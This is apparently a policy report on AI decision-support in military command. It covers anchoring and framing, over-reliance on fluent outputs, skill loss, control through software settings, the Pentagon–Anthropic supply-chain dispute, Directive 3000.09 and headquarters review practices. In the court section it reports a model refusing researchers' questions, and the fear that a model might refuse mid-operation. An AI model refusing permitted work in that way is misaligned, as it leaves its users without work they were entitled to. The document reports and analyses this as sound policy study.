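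### First proposals and chosen words

Software can also influence a decision before anyone accepts or refuses its advice, for example through anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked participants what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Although the participants knew the number was irrelevant, their median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

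A plan from software is meant to be relevant, so it could influence a commander's judgement more than an irrelevant anchor would. A commander who first sees a plan to cross two miles upstream may spend the morning moving the crossing by half a mile and never consider one downstream. The War College team may have anchored on its flawed AI plan in this way.

The way software presents options can influence which one a commander chooses, an effect called framing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists framing among the ways decision-support systems may undermine careful thought, and cites another paper by Tversky and Kahneman, from 1981. The psychologists asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safer response as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When they described the same response as letting 400 people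 die, 22 per cent did. The commander at the bridge might likewise choose differently depending on whether a screen reports that two thirds of a company will get across unhurt or that one third will be killed or wounded.

The list of options can frame a decision too. Wood and colleagues mention action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. A screen that ranks three ways to strike the warehouse but leaves out watching it for another day encourages that preference. The officer can still refuse all three, but has to think of the fourth option without help.

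Tversky and Kahneman's experiments involved neither officers nor AI. The mechanisms are general enough that officers probably share them, but the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown. Training and argument among staff might reduce it, and fatigue might increase it.

### When good writing passes for good reasoning

A language model's fluent text can mislead because readers often take clear writing as a sign of clear thinking. That is reasonably reliable with people, because a colleague who has not understood a problem usually struggles to explain it.

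The most relevant experiment comes from business. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On a problem the researchers chose because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. Graders still tended to rate the AI users' written recommendations more highly, so a commander who judged the recommendations by their writing would have preferred the group that was wrong more often.

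Newer models would probably solve that problem, but the risk would then arise with harder ones, where the user is less able to notice a mistake. The Fort Polk captains saw the same danger in orders that read well but contained errors.

Having the software explain its outputs only partly solves the problem. The West Point researchers cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made users check an output independently worked better. Few people seem to check habitually. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Respondents were describing everyday life, where a wrong answer usually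 does less harm than it would in a headquarters.

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one AI system need not apply to another. A staff cannot use the rate at which cadets accept wrong aircraft labels to predict how often it will accept bad paragraphs about the enemy's intentions. An aircraft label is right or wrong, and an officer can compare it with the picture, but a paragraph about intentions may be partly right, or right for the wrong reason.

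### Skills that nobody practises

An officer needs skill to doubt a recommendation, and people lose skills they do not use. The usual evidence comes from aviation. In 2009, the speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, became inconsistent and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues' CSET paper reports a concern that Airbus's protective automation had made pilots too dependent on it and eroded their ability to fly by hand. Automation has made flying much safer, but it also gives pilots less practice for the rare emergencies in which they have to take over.

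The crash alone is weak evidence of skill loss. The cockpit also produced so many alerts that the crew would have struggled to understand what was happening, and the CSET paper gives no figures on how pilots' skills changed over time. The evidence is weaker still for military planners, because none of the trials of AI in planning lasted long enough to show whether officers who stopped doing mission analysis by hand became worse at it.

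The concern is still reasonable. A major who has written fifty orders may keep the skill for years after software takes over the drafting, but a lieutenant who has only ever corrected drafts may never learn it. The gap could go unnoticed for a decade, until the lieutenant is the senior officer present and has nobody more experienced to ask.

### What happens when the system fails?

Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the Lantos commission that policymakers should look beyond how autonomous a system is and ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that a small change in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that investigators may be unable to work out why a complex one made a particular recommendation.

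His point applies to approval. An automatic gun that fires only at objects above a certain speed is highly autonomous, but an officer can learn its rule and predict its mistakes. A program that only ranks targets cannot fire on its own, yet it may drop a military truck from its list because of a shadow, which the officer cannot predict. The officer has a formal role in the decision in the second case, but may understand the machine better in the first.

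Autonomy still matters, because a person who has to approve each strike at least has a chance to stop a mistake. Chapa's questions help determine how useful that chance is. They also matter after a strike. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned the commission that when AI compresses the kill chain, it becomes difficult to establish whether humans exercised meaningful discernment at all. If investigators don't know why the software recommended a strike or why the officer approved it, they cannot tell whether the officer considered it carefully or approved it by reflex.

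### Replies from those who favour machine advice

Supporters of AI point out that people without it also make terrible mistakes under stress. They often cite the Vincennes, a strong example because the machine was right. But the crew had good advice and did not use it, so the case shows that people under stress can fail to use correct advice, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. The Air Force's third DASH round tested part of the supporters' argument. The best software produced valid options far more often than stressed crews did, but the published results do not show how well people judge such options.

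Another reply is that some users trust machines too little. In the aircraft experiments, Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct AI advice, many times the share in which participants followed wrong advice. Such distrust would be a serious problem, since an officer who ignores a correct warning can also kill civilians.

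However, this figure may greatly exaggerate under-trust. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44 per cent of rounds, so one would expect about 519 rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516, which suggests that their total includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. Under-trust is probably real, though, and the officers in Lushenko's survey had clear reservations.

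Supporters also argue that time saved on clerical work can go to review. The Fort Polk captains say this happened in their brigade, but nobody measured it. Even if they are right, the time saved may not help the person who needs it. A planning staff that saves five hours on drafting could use them to check the warehouse, but the officer with one minute to approve a strike on the launcher gains nothing from a faster order. The staff could help that officer by using the hours to write and rehearse clearer rules for such strikes, but they would have to do this before the launcher leaves the barn.

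## Who gains and who loses control when AI shapes decisions?

When a staff writes rules for strikes on rocket launchers before a battle, it takes over part of the decision from the officer who will have one minute to approve each strike. This is often sensible, but it means that the person who approves a strike may not be the one who controls it. AI tools can shift control to senior headquarters, to the people who configure the software, or to the companies that supply it. They can also spread control among so many people that nobody clearly has it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that the spread of commercial language models across Pentagon networks means "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority".

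### The general who can see the platoon

Suppose a general forty miles away can watch the same live drone video as a captain whose company is crossing a river. The captain stops under fire. The general sees an empty track to the left and orders the company to take it, without knowing that the captain stopped because the track is mined. Mission command leaves such choices to the person on the spot, but it developed when generals had no live view of the ground and so were less able to intervene.

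Matei and Reed favour more AI in command, but they acknowledge that this visibility can tempt leaders to "hover over every tactical decision". They also cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A general who watches everything may therefore take on too many decisions and decide less well.

The general would also run out of time. A division with three brigades, each with three battalions of three companies, has 27 companies. If each company refers one decision an hour to him, and each decision takes him two minutes, he spends 54 minutes of every hour on them. At three minutes each, he needs 81 minutes an hour and is 84 minutes behind after four hours.

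The evidence that senior officers will interfere comes more from past wars than from AI. Jensen and Kwon write that centralised control failed to keep pace with the battlefield in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the Army's renewed interest in mission command after 2012 reflected this. Neither they nor Matei and Reed count how often senior officers overrule juniors when both share an AI-supported picture of the battlefield. The Army could measure this in exercises by comparing headquarters that have such a picture with headquarters that don't.

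Supporters of AI reply that the same picture can let junior leaders act alone. Jensen and Kwon imagine a company commander in 2028 who uses drones, satellites and terrain models to find the ground that protects his flank, then sends a platoon there. Matei and Reed describe a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut who sees one important alert about a suspected armoured column and requests a strike while analysts at headquarters study the wider battle. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* adds that Western forces may be particularly well placed to use AI because they have long delegated decisions.

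These scenes are illustrations. The Ukrainian captain still has to request the strike, so the software has sped up his request without necessarily giving him more authority. A lot depends on how superiors react when they can all watch a junior leader make a mistake. A captain who knows the general is watching may start asking permission for things he used to do himself, even if his orders haven't changed.

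The captain near Bakhmut also sees a simple picture because the software has left out most of the data. Whoever decided what the software should show him has some control over what he does next.

### Control through settings

Before an operation, someone chooses which databases the software reads and what confidence score a model must reach before it marks an object on the map. Someone also writes a language model's standing instructions and decides how many points a plan loses for each casualty. These people may be staff officers, programmers or contractors, and the commander may never meet them.

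Changing one scoring weight can reverse a recommendation. Suppose software compares two ways of opening the road across the river with this formula, in which a lower score is better:

penalty = 5 × hours until the road opens + *w* × expected casualties

| Course of action | Hours | Casualties | Penalty if *w* = 1 | Penalty if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up the road | 10 | 60 | 110 | 170 |
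| Cross upstream | 18 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

When *w*, the weight on casualties, is 1, the software recommends the drive. When *w* is 2, it recommends the crossing, although nothing about the enemy or the brigade has changed. The drive opens the road eight hours sooner but causes 30 more casualties, or 3.75 for each hour saved. A weight of 1 means that saving an hour is worth up to five casualties, and a weight of 2 means it is worth only two and a half. The commander is supposed to make that judgement, but an engineer may have made it months earlier, without realising, by setting *w* to 1, and a commander who sees only the ranking cannot tell.

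Confidence thresholds can matter even more, because they affect what the commander sees at all. Software that marks only objects it classifies with at least 90 per cent confidence may leave a well-hidden gun off the map. At 60 per cent, it may show the gun among hundreds of false alarms. Old data can have a similar effect. The people who left a military label on the school in Minab influenced the target list years before the war.

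Planning software may also favour one way of thinking about war. Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach or run courses at Norway's staff college, argue in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that current AI tools best fit an Anglo-American tradition. Planners in this tradition break the enemy down into capabilities, needs and weaknesses to find its "centre of gravity", the source of strength on which the rest depends.

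They contrast this with two other European traditions. At the bridge, a staff that looks for the centre of gravity might decide that the defence depends on artillery supplied by one ammunition depot, then plan to hit the depot. A commander in the German tradition would expect the decisive point to emerge during the fight, and would watch for a place where the defenders thinned out. Planners in the Soviet tradition would put pressure on several crossings and the supply lines behind them, so that the enemy could not recover.

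Software that maps networks and ranks targets suits the first staff but offers less to the German-style commander, whose method depends on judgement in the moment. Sookermany and Slensvik fear that planners will gradually adapt to what the software can represent. They also warn that an enemy with a different approach to war may not have the weak point the analysis identifies.

Sookermany and Slensvik draw their evidence from teaching. Student teams that followed the standard procedure often reached similar conclusions quickly. In several exercises, teams that spent longer on questions such as how the enemy's leaders understood risk reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. Sookermany and Slensvik give no figures and do not present these exercises as tests of AI. The exercises suggest that a template can narrow a staff's thinking, but the claim that software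 will make this worse is still an inference.

A staff with a paper template has the same problem, and AI could help with it. A language model can draft an analysis of the bridge in each tradition within minutes, and few tired staffs would have time to do that themselves. A weight in a settings file is also easier to inspect than an operations officer's prejudices. But the commander has to know that the setting exists and have the authority and time to change it. The company that built a language model controls what the model learned in training, so no commander can change that.

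### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went to court over how much say a supplier should have. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

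In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that could be lawful. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. But it also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

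The Pentagon objected to a company setting such limits at all. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On Parnell's account, the two sides disagreed less about what the Pentagon should do than about who should decide.

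Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Central Command was still using Claude when the war against Iran began the next day.

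On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, supported the designation in writing, arguing that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also claimed that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports linked that operation to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

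Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
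| Position in November | Designation blocked | Designation in force |

The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motives, but their readings of the law were compatible. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court treated the California ruling as a different case because the 2018 law defines supply-chain risk more broadly than the law at issue in that case.

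The California court found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The appeals court focused on future versions, holding that Anthropic shapes each one through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It said a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law even if its intentions are good.

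The appeals court also found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at another agency. The California court gave that incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, wrote that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

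On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would leave US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

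#### Two legitimate worries

A company that can limit lawful military choices has power without answering to voters. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the President and the public. It adds that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. The argument about risk is most persuasive when a headquarters depends on one model. If that model refused to work on an urgent fire plan, the brigade would have no time to find another.

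But a restriction written into a contract is different from an unexpected refusal in battle, because the Pentagon can plan around the restriction or buy from someone else, as the California court said it was free to do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection would now count as a supply-chain risk too.

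The opposite worry is that the armed forces will use a model for work its maker considers it unfit for. The maker has watched the model fail in tests and may know of weaknesses that an officer would discover only in combat. But the maker's advice has limits, because the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model on classified networks and may have commercial or political reasons for caution. The Pentagon and cloud providers also run their own tests before approving each new version of Claude.

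Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon has enough capacity for such testing. On 1 May, the department increased the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but it did not expand its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal capacity to match.

The longer list gives the Pentagon alternatives if one company refuses its terms or fails to deliver. It does not give officers control over how any of the eight companies trains its models, which was the kind of influence that concerned the appeals court. Officers who use these models through Maven still depend on Palantir for the platform.

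### When everyone had a part in it

Suppose the brigade strikes the warehouse that its database lists as an ammunition store, but the building is full of refugees. A clerk kept the old label, an engineer set the threshold for warnings about outdated records, and the software ranked the warehouse first. An analyst confirmed that the building matched the one on the list, and the commander approved the strike after reading a summary of their work. Each of these people can truthfully say that the strike also depended on someone else.

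Commanders remain legally responsible when AI shapes their decisions. The law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states, not on software, and US commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. They answer for their own orders and can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. During the Iran war, officials similarly said that humans made the final decisions.

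However, a commander can be answerable for a decision without being guilty of a crime. He can lose his post because of a strike that went wrong, but a criminal court would usually need proof of what he knew or intended, and would judge him on the information reasonably available at the time. If he relied in good faith on a false record, he may not be guilty. The clerk and the engineer may not be guilty either, if they could not have foreseen the strike.

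Critics also argue that formal responsibility may not match actual influence. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, cited by Matei and Reed, warn that people who trust AI too much could in effect put it in command of human teams. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that AI could separate violence from "human moral agency". In their fictional example, an exhausted lieutenant colonel has 60 seconds to approve a strike. Software estimates that each minute of delay increases the risk to NATO forces by 42 per cent, and another program has already drafted the strike orders. She would be responsible for pressing the button, but other people built the system that produced the countdown, the risk estimate and the orders.

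Wilcox and Metcalf write that good staff officers "own" a problem, as if its outcome affected them personally. An officer who forwards a software-generated plan may feel less ownership of the problem, though nobody appears to have measured this.

Large staffs spread responsibility even without AI. The 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell had more chances to blame one another than a cell of 20 would. Software can also record who changed a weight, who opened a file and how long the commander looked at it before approving the strike. Those records could make responsibility easier to trace than in a headquarters that works on paper and by word of mouth.

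Such records help only if someone with the power to act on them reads them. After the Minab strike, neither the United States nor Palantir publicly accepted responsibility. Holding the commander responsible for everything gives him a strong reason to ask how the software works. But if only he can be punished, the engineer who chose the threshold has less reason to worry about getting it wrong.

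## Which rules and working practices protect human judgement?

US law holds commanders responsible for the strikes they order, but it sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain, as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". The rules that might give an officer the time and information to disagree with the software's output come mostly from Pentagon policy, which the department can change without Congress. Other protections depend on how each headquarters chooses to work.

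### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The best-known rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither this edition nor the 2012 original defines "appropriate levels." There is a case for leaving the phrase open, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets needs different supervision from a strike on a warehouse, but nobody can then measure whether a system meets the standard.

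The directive does not require a person to approve each target. With an autonomous weapon, commanders can exercise their judgement beforehand, when they choose the area, the time and the kinds of target.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete:

- The department must test each system under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.
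- Trained operators must readily understand the controls and be able to see what the system is doing.
- The technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The main exceptions are defensive systems that shoot at objects such as missiles while an operator supervises. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

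### Does the directive cover software that only recommends?

The department's rules exclude systems "that are not weapon systems". But they count a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software points out possible targets or ranks the ones an operator has selected, while the operator keeps control over the choice of targets. Whether the exclusion applies to a particular program therefore depends on whether the program is part of a weapon system.

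| Software | Does the 2023 directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that drafts the brigade's order | No | No |
| Maven, ranking targets on a headquarters map | Unclear: only if the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon system | No |
| A program inside a missile launcher that marks targets for the crew | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A drone that picks its own targets after launch | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Usually |

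Two officers could get the same advice from the same kind of program, but the directive would clearly protect only the officer whose program was in the launcher. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating kill-chain software as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

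If the directive covered Maven, the Pentagon would have to make Maven's data sources auditable. That might have helped someone notice the old military label on the school in Minab. But if every map and database counted as a weapon, reviewers might struggle to keep up with routine software updates. A narrower rule could apply the directive's requirements for testing, clear displays and auditable data to any program that recommends a target, whether or not it is part of a weapon.

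NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use and specific testing of AI. That description fits AI that only advises, but it is too broad because the department requires tests of AI inside weapons.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, which the directive reprints, are worded to apply to AI capabilities in general, so they also cover advisory software. They require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" but again leave "appropriate" undefined.

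### The revision due in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the current requirement when it reported on the Lantos commission's hearing of 16 September. The 2023 wording is therefore the best available guide, though an update could replace it at any time.

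Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to Hegseth, described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then end US access to their bases. He also asked how the new version would deal with targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which the 2023 text leaves unclear.

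Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where "controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". The memorandum makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and gives no new protection to an officer who has one minute to approve a strike.

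The memorandum did set useful tasks due within 120 days, by 3 October, including common methods for testing AI, a strategy for managing its risks, and a curriculum to teach staff what AI can and cannot do. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the priority has shifted decisively from governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies and ran the aircraft experiments, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Much depends on the details of the new directive.

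In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine that envisions a shift towards less human control, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon did not release the revision. The doctrine says humans initiate actions in today's systems, and it envisions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

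Whether a person initiates each strike or only monitors it could matter a great deal when that person is busy. A strike that the person has to start will not happen, but one the person only monitors may go ahead unless someone stops it in time. The doctrine describes a possible future, so it does not contradict the official's account of present practice. A new directive could allow that future or rule it out.

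### Is slowness the greater risk?

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, which means redesigning work around AI instead of adding AI to existing procedures. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy lets a Barrier Removal Board waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. It also requires the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, but leaves the method to later guidance.

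Officials have a serious argument for hurrying. A rival may field similar tools first, and soldiers suffer when they lack a useful one. The Decoder relays a report that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If that figure is right and the output is sound, each month of delay wastes a lot of skilled work. In its strategy, the Navy adopts the wider Pentagon view that delay is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (software that does not quite do what its users intend), and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were already at war.

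Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how soon users would notice a flaw. Suppose a new planning model prevents one serious staff error a month if it works properly, but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that adds five a month. A two-month test that is sure to find the flaw leads to 1.8 more errors on average, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the staff spends those two months without a good model. Skipping the test adds an average of half an error for every month that a flaw would go unnoticed. The test is therefore worthwhile if users would need more than 3.6 months to notice the flaw.

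The Pentagon's approach makes more sense if flaws are obvious, but testing first makes more sense if they are hard to notice, such as an omission from a tidy draft. Over-reliance strengthens the case for testing first, because people who trust the software too much will take longer to notice its flaws.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the barriers to speed were "long overdue for removal", but that the Pentagon has not built up the testing, staff and legal capacity to match. Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, so one round of tests could stay valid for years, but language models do many tasks and change constantly. Kane and Chaudhry also expect operators to stop using a model if nobody has worked out where it fails, in which case rushing it into service gains nothing.

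Advanced models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions on HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark. Current models may do much better, but the wide range probably still matters, because a staff cannot assume that a model that is reliable on one task will be reliable on the next.

Some of their criticism of the June memorandum is too strong. They say it gave agencies one month to make new models available, but the published wording is only "without delay". They also say it named no office responsible for assurance, but it directed the Secretary of War (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence to produce testing methods. They are right that it allocated no money for this work, and the methods will be of little use without people to apply them.

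### Who looks for civilian harm?

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce civilian harm, with a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to lead analysis and training. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre. In May 2026 the department's inspector general reported serious problems with the programme, according to Military Times. Staff had left or been reassigned, funding for its data platform had ended, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

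An organisation can learn from a bad strike only if staff investigate it, a database preserves their findings, and senior officials make changes in response. Otherwise, an officer may approve a recommendation from software that made the same kind of mistake a month earlier at another headquarters.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the Lantos hearing that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties, which Congress requires under Section 1057, should include whether AI was involved. A yes or no would reveal little if nearly every target passes through Maven. The reports would be more useful if they included whether software had found the target, ranked it or chosen the weapon, and what the reviewer checked. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wants the Pentagon to review past strikes to see whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets correctly.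 Those reviews should include strikes with no reported casualties, because an error rate cannot be calculated from known disasters alone.

### What Congress could add

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March 2026 to ask whether anyone had used AI to identify the Minab school as a target. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and protections against civilian harm. Hearings can force officials to explain themselves, but they do not bind commanders.

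Legislation could protect human judgement. A Senate panel has backed rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome Senate moves to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but find that important gaps remain in civilian protection.

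Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could bring testers closer to the troops who use the systems, but it could also leave the command judging equipment that it wants to succeed. In October only the Senate committee's version of the bill contained the provision, so the final law might not include it.

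The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that don't come from a law. The directive on autonomous weapons is a policy, so the board could in principle waive its testing requirements. If Congress passed a law requiring tests of targeting software, the board could not waive that requirement.

### Working practices in a headquarters

Even a good law can't make a tired officer think carefully about a recommendation. Officers and researchers have proposed several working practices to help, but few have been properly tested.

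| Practice | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People frame the problem before consulting AI | Anchoring on the software's first proposal | Perhaps half an hour at the start | Recommended after wargames, with mixed support from experiments |
| Named officers validate each product | Errors in polished text, and checks that everyone leaves to someone else | Minutes to hours, depending on length | Section chiefs caught errors in one brigade, with no count of those they missed |
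| The staff asks for competing framings | Seeing the problem in only one way | Time to read each version | Recommended only |
| AI questions the plan but does not write the intent | Blind spots, and weaker ownership of the decision | A few minutes in a meeting | One brigade used it, with no comparison |
| The staff rehearses without the tools | Lost skills, and jammed or broken networks | A full planning cycle at manual speed | Recommended only |
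| The headquarters logs decisions | Mistakes that nobody can trace | Almost none if automatic, more if officers write reasons | Recommended only |
| The commander reserves saved time for review | Faster work that leaves no more time to think | Part of the time saved | Recommended only |

#### Thinking first

Wilcox and Metcalf want people to spend time on a problem before "running it by" a language model. The brigade commander and planners could spend half an hour writing down the purpose of the crossing, the loss they fear most, two ways to cross, and what would change their minds. They could then compare the software's plan with what they wrote.

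The writing may matter more than delaying the use of AI. The organisers of the War College's Pacific game discouraged AI at the start, yet the team still kept to the AI's flawed plan once they could use it. One game is not conclusive, but the aircraft experiments had a similar result. Participants always answered before seeing any advice, yet cadets still sometimes followed wrong AI advice. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiments cannot show how much answering first helped, but they do show that it does not always stop people from following wrong advice.

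Romeo and Conti's review of research on over-reliance gives more support to checks that make people do some of the work. In a headquarters, for example, the supply officer could enter a rough estimate of the fuel needed before seeing the software's estimate. If the officer expects 20,000 litres and the software gives 60,000, the officer can investigate the difference. This takes a minute for one figure but would take far too long for every line of an order, so the staff would have to choose the figures where an error could ruin the operation.

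Training may help too, although the cadets' better results do not prove it. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to "break models in training" to learn the models' limits. In War College experiments with Northern Command, language models were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about maps and at remembering long exchanges. Newer models have different weaknesses, so staffs would have to repeat the exercise with each one. A 30-day schedule for new models would make that harder.

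#### Checking and questioning

In their Modern War Institute article, the Fort Polk captains recommend naming a validator for each type of product and keeping a single authoritative copy of every document, with a record of its versions. The artillery officer would sign for the fire plan and the engineer for the boats. Version control matters because someone may change a timetable after an officer has checked it.

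Reading an order can take little time if several people work at once. At three minutes a page, one reader needs two hours for a 40-page order, but five section chiefs who divide it equally need only 24 minutes. Someone must still read the whole order, because the fire plan and the boat timetable can each look right alone but contradict each other.

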